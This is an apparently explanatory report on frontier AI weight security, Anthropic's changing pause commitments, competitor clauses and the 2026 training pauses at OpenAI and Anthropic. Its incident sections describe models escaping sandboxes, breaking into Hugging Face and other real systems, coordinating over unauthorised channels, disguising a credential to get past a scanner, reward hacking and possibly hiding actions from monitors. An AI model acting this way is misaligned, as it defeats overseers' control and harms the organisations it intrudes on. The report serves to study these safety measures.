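The model would be long obsolete by then. The cap also works when nobody has noticed the thief, so Thiergart and colleagues rely on it in case detection fails. But the size of the cap matters a great deal, since at 10 gigabytes a day thieves could steal the same weights in 100 days. A single cap also has to cover all the developer's copies. If ten enclaves each held the full weights and had a separate allowance of 100 megabytes a day, thieves could take a different tenth from each and finish in under three years.

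How much the cap restricts a developer depends on what the model is for. A hundred megabytes of plain English text is about 17 million words. That is plenty for a company's own researchers, but at 500 words per person it would serve only about 33,000 people a day, far fewer than use a popular chatbot. The draft is mainly meant for a developer close to automating AI research, which may gain more from running the model internally than from selling access to it.

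RAND's experts disagreed about limiting output. Some thought it was extremely useful and would barely affect legitimate work, while others thought it was ineffective and would severely harm that work. It would also make training across several sites harder. Thiergart and colleagues propose that staff carry large amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted drives, and they admit that this may make such training infeasible.

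### Insiders, hardware and stolen ideas

A cap on network traffic can't stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a drive, so the draft standard requires two authorised people to be present at all times wherever staff can reach the protected systems. It also requires two people to approve critical operations on the weights. A former Google employee, commenting on Hobbhahn's post, said Google had a similar arrangement that split control among several keyholders, so an attacker would gain nothing by threatening one keyholder's family.

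The cap also works only if nobody has tampered with the hardware. Somebody could alter a chip during manufacture to add a back door that bypasses every other protection. Developers can inspect chips when they arrive, but only the manufacturers can guard the design and production.

Algorithms are even harder to contain than weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a later RAND report, identifies 44 ways of stealing the techniques that make AI systems better. A few lines of code or a brief conversation can be enough to reveal one, so a limit of 100 megabytes a day wouldn't help. The report recommends compartmentalisation, in which each researcher learns only what their own work requires. Defending against the strongest states could require isolated facilities, intensive vetting, and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. A company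 that adopted all these measures would lose much of the open discussion that researchers are used to.

Rivals can also catch up without stealing anything. Another commenter on Hobbhahn's post noted that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released a model roughly comparable to OpenAI's o1 nine weeks after o1 came out, probably without taking any weights. Even perfect security would have kept OpenAI ahead for only a couple of months. Security also makes no difference for models whose developers publish the weights. These include most of the known frontier models from China, according to *Securing AI from exfiltration*, a Substack post.

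Finally, the model itself might try to steal its weights. The former Google employee criticised RAND for overlooking an AI that tries to escape during training or testing. Thiergart and colleagues do count this as a form of insider threat, but they leave measures aimed specifically at misaligned AI to later versions. Many of the same defences would still help, since a model would need as many years as a human thief to send its weights out under the cap.

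### What research can supply

Technical research can supply only part of weight security. The parts that most clearly depend on research are confidential computing, tamper-resistant chips and hardware that enforces bandwidth limits. The experts RAND interviewed overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step, although it wasn't ready for production in 2024. Two years later, Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for instance, depended on a separate processor for part of their protection, and commercial chip makers didn't try to defend against physical attacks.

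A 2024 research design called Ascend-CC gets around the first of these problems by removing the need to trust the separate processor. But a chip maker has to adopt such a design, and new security features take years to reach a finished chip. Thiergart and colleagues urge AI developers to approach manufacturers while a chip is still being designed, because developers can't influence it afterwards.

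Meeting the draft standard largely takes engineering, money and discipline, but its goal of preventing sabotage also requires a scientific breakthrough. Attackers can plant material in training data that makes a model misbehave later, and the best available detectors don't reliably catch sophisticated attempts. RAND's 2024 levels don't depend on solving this problem because they only concern theft.

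Technical research cannot meet the remaining requirements. Somebody has to pay for data centres with shielded walls, guarded entrances and duplicate equipment from different suppliers. Staff have to accept slower work, because inside a weight enclave they couldn't write and run code interactively, and every program would need testing and a cryptographic signature first. This would also slow safety work such as interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings and would have to take place inside the enclave because it needs direct access to the weights. Tighter security may therefore delay some of the alignment work that a developer's plan depends on.

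Companies may be unable to vet staff well enough, however much they spend. The draft has five tiers of checks, and the highest includes verified interviews with the employee and people who know them, as well as intensive monitoring at work. Thiergart and colleagues consider this the closest a private company can feasibly get to government security clearances, and they don't know whether it is enough. A government could share intelligence about applicants, or pass a law that permits deeper checks. It could also give developers access to the strongest network encryption devices, which only the US government and its contractors can use.

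*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, from the American think tank IFP, proposes that the United States do much of the work needed to reach that level through a national programme covering hardware, software, personnel and facilities. The government would still have to agree to fund it.

### Actual security levels and the SL5 standard

There is little evidence on how secure frontier developers are. Lisa Thiergart, the draft standard's first author, estimated in *Security*, an undated talk, that most were just finishing SL2 and getting solidly to SL3, with perhaps the most advanced starting on parts of SL4. She said that this was her own estimate and that the real levels weren't public. If she is right, most developers were at least one full level below Hobbhahn's minimum.

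An older dispute about Google supports the same conclusion. The former employee thought Google already had better digital security than the US government, citing the company's response to North Korean threats. Another commenter replied that keeping out North Korea is much easier than keeping out every Chinese operation. The commenter also cited Google's own safety framework, in which the first step up from the company's existing security was roughly SL3. This implies that Google was below SL3 when it wrote the framework, though it doesn't show Google's level in 2026.

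The evidence about the top of the scale is firmer. If commercial chips still fell short of the draft standard in March 2026, no developer that relied on them could have met it. The standard is also at an early stage. The SL5 Task Force started work in March 2025, and version 0.1 covers only the requirements that developers must plan years ahead, such as those for buildings and chips. Its acknowledgements list OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief as contributors, although this doesn't mean they endorse the contents. According to a staff profile at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, the team is now building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier developers.

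The Task Force wants SL5 to be achievable by 2028 or 2029, which fits RAND's estimate of about five years from 2024. Hobbhahn's median date for an AI that could replace a top researcher was 2027, and the draft standard cites OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028. Even if the Task Force meets its schedule, SL5 could arrive a year or two after developers first need it.

Even if the Task Force succeeds, developers will only have the option of switching to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Executives would still have to make that decision and accept slower research while their rivals carried on. *Securing AI from exfiltration* says developers' security teams want more security but try not to slow development down. They can manage both for a while at the lower levels, but according to RAND, SL4 already requires serious sacrifices in productivity.

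## Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 to 2026

A company that slows its research to protect a model's weights loses ground to rivals that don't, and one that stops a training run altogether loses even more. Outsiders can't know in advance whether a company would do either, but they can read what it has promised and watch what happens to the promise as its models get more capable. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) provides the longest record of this kind. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, Anthropic was the first company to publish such a policy.

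### What the first version promised

Version 1.0, which Anthropic (2023) put into effect on 19 September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous biological materials. Anthropic placed its models at the time at ASL-2, because they showed early signs of dangerous abilities but didn't yet pose a risk of catastrophe. A model would reach ASL-3 if access to it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic had to have ASL-3 containment measures, mainly security for the weights, in place before training such a model, and further safeguards in place before anyone could use it.

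Anthropic committed to pause scaling or delay new releases "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with the safety procedures for the relevant level. Scaling meant making models more capable through more computing power or better algorithms. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, called this commitment perhaps the most notable aspect of the RSP.

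Anthropic promised to test for ASL-3 abilities every three months and whenever effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) had grown fourfold. It aimed to set the warning threshold so that a model would need six times the effective compute to reach the dangerous level. A model that almost triggered a warning at one test could then have its effective compute grow fourfold before the next and still fall short of that level. If a model triggered a warning and the safeguards weren't ready, training would stop while staff checked for a false alarm. If the alarm was real, training would resume only once Anthropic had defined the next safety level and put its containment measures in place. If the model had already passed the dangerous level, the company would lock down the weights and consider deleting them.

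Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. A footnote said that other companies' models posing a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to." The policy made an exception for extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe. Even then, Anthropic would loosen its restrictions only in consultation with governments.

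The company's board could amend all of this after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Bowman describes as having a controlling role. The promise therefore bound Anthropic only as long as its directors wanted to keep it.

### Three revisions in 2024 and 2025

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect in October 2024. Anthropic still promised to pause training any model that needed ASL-3 security until that security was in place. But executives could now approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, and the company expected rarely to need to go further. It also dropped the sixfold margin, because the science of testing wasn't mature enough to determine how large a margin should be, and lengthened the interval between tests to six months. In its public log of changes, Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished one round of tests three days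 late under the old rules, and that some tests left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities.

The most important change, in another footnote, was that Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would add little to a risk that already existed. If it did lower them, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate. The company had rejected much the same reasoning thirteen months earlier. The idea that rivals could justify weaker safeguards was therefore in the policy well before the 2026 rewrite.

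The two revisions in 2025 were smaller. In March, Anthropic dropped its commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below, since dangerous capabilities don't appear in neat groups. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), released in May, removed sophisticated insiders from the thieves that ASL-3 security had to stop. Anthropic argued that widespread misuse of a model was a bigger worry than theft by a few employees. That is plausible, but the company relaxed the requirement in the same month that it activated its ASL-3 safeguards.

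Anthropic never had to act on its promise to pause at ASL-3. In announcing the policy's next version, Anthropic (2026) reports that it put the safeguards in place on its own and at reasonable cost.

### Version 3.0

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wants to promote the industry-wide measures, but writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

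Version 2.2 required, at minimum, that the weights of a model that could dramatically speed up AI progress be protected against theft by states. Version 3.0 moves this level of protection, roughly RAND's SL4, to its industry-wide recommendations. Anthropic itself plans to fund and complete ambitious security research projects. These might produce security as good as SL4 or better, but the company no longer has to wait for the results before it goes ahead.

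Two kinds of public document partly fill the gap. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, and Anthropic grades its own progress towards them. Anthropic describes these as public goals rather than hard commitments, though it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it has fallen short. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, assesses the dangers of the company's models and explains why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify those dangers.

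If Anthropic defends a decision in a Risk Report partly by arguing that rivals pose similar risks anyway, it must compare its safeguards with theirs and list what it has done to encourage regulation. The board and the trust must approve the report if this argument plays a major role. Independent experts must review any report that covers a "highly capable" model and leaves important information out of the public version.

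A promise to delay survives in an appendix, for two situations:

- **Anthropic is ahead.** It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. Anthropic will then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
- **All its close competitors are careful.** There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument for safety. Anthropic will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

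The appendix contains no promise for a close race in which some rivals have weak safeguards, although Anthropic says it rewrote the policy to prepare for that situation.

The company also decides when a model counts as highly capable, and it has changed the definition more than once. In version 3.0, the model had to be able to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. By July 2026, under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), models qualified if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if the automation of research could plausibly have doubled the pace of AI progress. Doubling the pace is a high bar. If computing power and efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, the combined improvement is ninefold, and a year at double the pace would bring an 81-fold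 improvement (9 × 9). Anthropic added that it wouldn't count a dramatic speed-up from AI tools if other factors slowed progress enough to keep the overall pace constant. It concedes that the threshold has been difficult to define.

After readers asked for clarification, Anthropic stated in April that it could still pause whenever it saw fit. The company also writes in the policy that it "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases that the appendix doesn't cover. This gives outsiders some idea of what the current leadership intends, but it isn't binding.

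Anthropic's policy gets a mixed result on Bowman's LeCun test, which is whether a policy would still work if the person carrying it out thought worries about AGI were mostly nonsense. That person could always decide that the evidence of a lead wasn't clear enough, and so would never have to pause. They would still have to publish Risk Reports, though, which would give outsiders a better chance of noticing this.

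### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledges that this hasn't happened yet but considers it likely enough to plan for.

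Anthropic gave three further reasons why the old policy was not working well when it announced the new version. First, the thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic's models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic also supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were still unclear, partly because newer models are available by the time such a study ends. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to meet the highest safety levels alone, and Anthropic cited RAND's conclusion about SL5 as an example.

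Anthropic could have kept the promise by defining the higher levels so loosely that it was sure to meet them, but it decided this would defeat the purpose.

Better tests might fix the ambiguity, so much of this part of the problem is a matter for research. But ambiguity alone is a weak reason to drop a promise to pause. Under version 2.2, if Anthropic couldn't show that a model was below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. Uncertainty became a problem because it left everyone else unconvinced that action was needed, and Anthropic wasn't willing to take on the burden of the higher levels alone.

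GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to maintain commitments it won't follow. It welcomes the roadmap and the Risk Reports, but points out that they still rely largely on Anthropic reporting on itself. It also worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return.

Others feel misled. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one person recalled that almost every Anthropic employee they had spoken to called the RSP an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. The commenter made an exception for Holden Karnofsky, whom they described as clear and consistent. Another commenter disputed this exception because Karnofsky had written a report in favour of "if-then commitments", which tie specific safeguards to specific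 capabilities.

GovAI's point and the commenter's are compatible. Version 3.0 probably describes what Anthropic would do more accurately than version 1.0 did. If so, anyone who relied on the 2023 wording was too optimistic about a link that their plan needed. An auditor should treat a pledge that the company can amend as some evidence that it will pause, but shouldn't mark the link as met.

### Competitor clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

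OpenAI and Google DeepMind published broadly similar frameworks after Anthropic's first version, and by 2025 both had clauses about competitors.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that reducing its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer.

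The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is looser and has no list of conditions like OpenAI's. It treats some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they do society little good unless every relevant developer adopts them. Google DeepMind's own adoption of these safeguards may depend on what other developers do.

OpenAI's requirement to keep stronger protections than the rival is the most useful of these conditions, because it limits how far standards can fall in a single step, though they can still fall. If a reckless developer drops to almost no protection, OpenAI can drop to slightly more than that, provided it still judges that the overall risk hasn't grown much. That judgement gets easier as the rest of the industry gets worse, because one more dangerous model adds less to the overall risk. Anthropic's 2024 footnote had the same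 weakness and didn't require the company to do better than the rival. Anthropic's 2026 appendix instead commits it to matching rivals who are careful.

### Pausing and racing as a game

A simple model from game theory shows why companies write such clauses. Suppose developers A and B each choose whether to pause or race. If both pause, each gets a payoff of 3, and if both race, each gets 1. If only one pauses, it gets 0 and the other gets 4.

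| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If developer B pauses, developer A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 1, although each would get 3 if both paused. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and trust doesn't solve it, because a developer that is certain its rival will pause still does better by racing.

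Now suppose both developers come to fear that racing could end in a catastrophe that would hurt the winner too. This lowers the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 2.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Pausing is now A's best choice if B pauses, but racing is still best if B races. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, and here trust matters a great deal. Let p be the probability, in A's view, that B will pause. A's expected payoffs are:

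Pause: 3p + 0 × (1 − p) = 3p

Race: 2p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + p

Pausing is better when 3p > 1 + p, which means when p is above 50%.

Evidence of danger can turn the first game into the second, but only if it convinces both developers. If A is convinced and B isn't, B still has the payoffs of the first table and will race. A knows this, so it races too. Anthropic's ambiguous test results are therefore a problem, because evidence that worries the company that collected it may not convince a rival.

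A developer could also become afraid enough to pause alone. This would happen if A thought a race between two developers was worse for it than falling behind, so that the payoff of 1 fell below 0. In 2023 Anthropic wrote as if it would accept falling behind. In 2026 it argued that pausing alone is worse than racing, because the careful company loses its influence and the danger remains. Whether that is right depends on how much the danger falls when one developer leaves the race, and on how much good a company at the frontier does. Anthropic has a financial interest in the answer.

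Verification, meaning ways for each developer to check on the other, helps in both games. It raises p in the second game, and in the first it allows a deal in which each developer pauses for as long as the other does. If cheating is quickly visible, nobody can race alone for long, so the realistic choice is between both pausing, for 3 each, and both racing, for 1 each. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors is half of such a deal. But it takes effect only when there is strong evidence about all of them, and if every developer waited for such evidence about the others, none would act. Risk Reports provide some of that evidence, to the extent that rivals believe what a company writes about itself.

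A law can change the first game even if the developers don't trust each other. If the penalty for racing is f, a developer that races alone gets 4 − f, and each developer gets 1 − f if both race. Once f is above 1, pausing is better whatever the other developer does. The penalty must be higher if the regulator misses some breaches. If each breach has a 50% chance of being caught, f must be above 2. The law also has to apply to every serious competitor, including those in other countries.

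### Amodei's call to pace the frontier

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, "is starting to happen across the industry". He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation.

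Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. This fits the model, since letting in outside evaluators sets a developer back only a little, far less than slowing down while its rivals continue would. The evaluators could also give rivals better evidence than a company's own reports do, which would make the second step easier.

Two rivals responded warmly. The Indian news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) that Altman agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development and pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Musk, who runs the developer xAI, posted "Dario is right" but did not commit xAI to anything. Altman's pledge was more concrete, but it covered only access for evaluators, and thezvi judged that OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research fell short of it. The pledge did not cover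 the speed of development, although both OpenAI and Anthropic had halted some training that summer.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was less enthusiastic about a slowdown. ETV Bharat, an Indian news outlet, reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) that he implied an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, because Meta had already held back a model on its own over safety and security worries. A company can delay a single release by itself, but if Meta stayed out of a coordinated slowdown, the developers that joined would risk slowing down while a competitor continued, which is the position Anthropic rewrote its policy to avoid.

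## The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its written promise to pause. Over the rest of the year, Anthropic and OpenAI each stopped some of their work because of safety concerns. These stops are better evidence of willingness to pause than a policy document is, because the companies lost time and money by stopping.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The main trigger came in July, when OpenAI was testing how well AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own using software tools) could hack. The agents escaped a supposedly sealed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent evaluation group, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised channel and that about 700 took part in the break-in, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe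 limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026).

OpenAI's investigation traced most of the intrusion to a research model available only inside the company, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The investigation also suggested that OpenAI's training had accidentally contributed to the intrusion. In one run, agents had increasingly learned to probe and exploit parts of their environment.

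Before the break-in became public, OpenAI had withdrawn a model designed to work alone for very long periods from internal use because of similar behaviour. It disclosed this on 20 July in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). Staff had told the model to post some results only on the company's internal chat, but it spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and published them on a public website. In another task, it disguised a login credential to get it past a security scanner. OpenAI's existing tests had missed this tendency, so the company built a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging one action at a time. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour and missed only minor cases, so it restored limited access.

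### OpenAI's stops in August and September

After the break-in, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it then reviewed each research job to decide which could safely resume.

In early August, OpenAI's tests showed that an upcoming model called Astra was so good at hacking that the company could no longer rule out the Critical level of its Preparedness Framework. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. A day after reaching this conclusion, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was stopping all internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security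 requirements. Fortune (2026) reported that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at this threshold. A White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said OpenAI had told the US government about the delay voluntarily.

On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August. It was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September, when it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical level.

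Another escape led to the September stop. During training, a research model exploited a configuration error and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and stopped using them internally with tools. It then had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses before resuming on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's account, published three weeks later.

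OpenAI therefore ended the September pause and resumed training the models without internet access. But outside confirmation of its security was incomplete. Earlier in the year, a pilot review by METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

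While training was stopped, OpenAI also shelved Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Exame, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model had done worse in safety tests. The news came on the eve of OpenAI's annual developer conference.

### Anthropic's stops

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to examine its own tests. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems because a contractor had left a test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic managed to reach two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. A few days later UK AISI reported that another model, Claude Mythos 5, had taken unauthorised actions online during one of its tests.

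Anthropic stopped outside organisations from running hacking tests on its unreleased models, and briefly stopped its own. It also suspended the riskier reinforcement learning environments (the simulated tasks models train on) for several weeks. By 31 August, when it published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the outside and internal tests and most of the training had resumed.

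In November, Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model, though no incident had forced it to. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. The delay was to last at least six weeks, from November to January, so that Anthropic could improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei announced it on 30 November in a second essay on pacing AI development. According to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026), he said Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January.

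The developers made all the decisions in this table themselves.

| When | What stopped | Trigger | Length | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed 20 July | OpenAI: internal use of a long-horizon model | The model got around its restrictions | Undisclosed; limited access returned weeks before the disclosure | New safeguards catch the earlier failures |
| From 7 August | OpenAI: Astra work with inadequate security | Possible Critical hacking ability | Varied; many jobs still on hold on 18 August | Each job meets the stricter security requirements |
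| Disclosed 18 August | OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Hugging Face and the Astra results | Two weeks | Hardened environments and wider monitoring |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Hugging Face and the Astra results | Start date undisclosed | New safety and security requirements in place |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI: training and internal tool use of its most capable models | A model reached the internet | 11 days, by OpenAI's count | OpenAI's confidence in additional safeguards |
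| Reported 28 September | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Worse results in safety tests | Open-ended when reported | None reported |
| August | Anthropic: outside hacking tests of unreleased models | Unauthorised access to real systems | Over by 31 August | Partners follow new security practices |
| August | Anthropic: riskier training environments | Unauthorised access to real systems | Several weeks, longer for some | A working monitor, or manual review |
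| November to January | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | A higher internal standard | At least six weeks | Anthropic's satisfaction with security and alignment |
| Announced 30 November | Anthropic: general release of some newer models | Weak filters against misuse | Open-ended | Better filters |

### Safety cases for training

On 28 September, while its own training was still stopped, OpenAI proposed requiring safety documentation, and eventually full safety cases, before frontier training runs continue. The proposal matters most when the evidence is ambiguous. Under an ordinary pause rule, somebody has to show that a run is dangerous before it stops. The proposal would reverse that burden of proof, so unclear test results would count against continuing.

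Part of this was in force by November. OpenAI had built a system called Control Room, described in The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. The software that runs a model needs Control Room's permission before producing any output, and OpenAI can stop a research job within 35 seconds by withdrawing that permission. If Control Room itself fails, frontier research models can't run. Any job in which a model acts as an agent needs an approved safety case.

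Control Room makes a stop quick and reliable once a person or an automated monitor has decided on it. But better software can't settle whether OpenAI would accept a weak safety case to avoid a delay of months.

### Evidence that developers would stop for longer

The companies didn't always wait for proof of danger. OpenAI restricted work on Astra when it couldn't rule out the Critical level, more than three weeks before it confirmed the result. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of test results, and Anthropic delayed pretraining though no incident had occurred.

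Anthropic had also acted on internal warnings before the summer. In February it discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after noticing signs of reward hacking (earning rewards without doing the task properly). In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month because staff were creating new ones faster than they could check them. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use. Around the same time, it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped work on most new features.

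Some pauses came at awkward times for companies competing with each other. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, within days of the start of OpenAI's September pause. Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. Tech Trenches' sceptical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* mentions both.

Both companies also diverted resources to safety. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) argued that Anthropic had done more than delay a training run, because it was also moving many researchers from improving capabilities to safety. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that dozens of engineers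 had already moved and more than 100 employees were due to follow.

### Reasons to discount the pauses

Outsiders can't check most of these claims. The blogger at Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining, or will see when it begins. The company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, filed on 26 October. The blogger accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But Anthropic publicly announced the delay as a safety measure eleven days after its shares began trading, when it had an obvious interest in looking responsible.

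The length of OpenAI's September pause is unclear. If it lasted eleven days and ended on 1 October, it began on 20 September, the day of the escape. But Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* dates the decision to pause to Friday 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. That would make the pause six days long. OpenAI may have stopped one run on the 20th and the rest later in the week.

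The pauses were also partial. OpenAI continued smaller training runs in August, and Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research during its pretraining delay. Amodei admits this research will make up some of the lost time. A developer that holds back a release loses sales but can still use the model internally, including to build the next one. The two companies' pauses overlapped in August, so neither was pausing alone then.

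Most of the pauses had a clear way to end. If agents escape through a badly configured network, engineers can repair the network, test it and restart training within weeks. Evidence that a model might be hiding its aims is much harder to resolve. Researchers might need months to work out whether the problem was real, and could finish without an answer. A company may not be willing to wait for research with no end date, even if it would wait for a repair.

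The Hugging Face incident is an example of a developer not stopping when the evidence was ambiguous. OpenAI saw warning signs weeks beforehand, and concedes in its technical report that with hindsight some of them "could have triggered an earlier response". Anthropic had less warning, because its pre-release tests didn't reveal how badly its models might behave. But its reviewers had also dismissed some justified alerts about training environments as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use for longer.

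### How much the pauses prove

The safety plans in earlier sections may need a developer to stop training for months on ambiguous internal evidence while a rival carries on. Each part of this has happened separately, but neither company is known to have done all of it at once. Anthropic held back Mythos for four months, but it was withholding a release rather than stopping training, and it believed it was ahead. OpenAI restricted Astra on uncertain evidence. It also stopped training in September while Anthropic was selling a new model, but by then it had already confirmed an escape.

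A calculation with invented numbers shows how much a short stop should change an auditor's mind. Suppose the auditor starts with a 20% chance that a developer would make the long stop. A developer of that kind would almost certainly also stop for a few weeks after its models broke into other organisations, say with a probability of 95%. A developer that would never make the long stop might still make the short one with a probability of 70%, to limit the legal and commercial damage. After seeing a short stop, the auditor should raise the estimate to:

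(0.2 × 0.95) ÷ (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.7) ≈ 25%

Anthropic's pretraining delay deserves more weight because no incident forced it. If developers that would make the long stop are twice as likely as others to announce such a delay, the estimated chance of the long stop rises from 25% to about 40%. Even then, a plan that needs the long stop would fail more often than not.

Anthropic's own rules suggest how much competition shortens a pause. The company now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to make later models more capable, although it exempts safety and security research. Amodei wants the law to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days, roughly four to six times as long. UNN attributes the difference to pressure from investors and rivals.

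OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also wants developers to slow down together. On 22 November he proposed that they agree on a limit to their models' capabilities and not exceed it until they can monitor the models better. Exame notes that no company had agreed to this and that developers would first need a common way to measure capability.

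## Spending a lead of one to twelve months

The stops at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 mostly lasted days or weeks, and the companies used them largely for repairs. A company well ahead of its rivals could stop for longer and spend the time on safety research. Its progress would depend on how long the lead really was and how much AI systems could help with the research.

A plan for a company in this position came out in July 2026 with *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group is a non-profit and the scenario's six authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. In Plan A, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) from 2030 to 2040. An alignment roadmap published with the scenario also covers Plan C, in which there is no such agreement and one company has to make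 do with whatever lead it has. The roadmap's authors call it a very rough draft.

### Plan C's four phases

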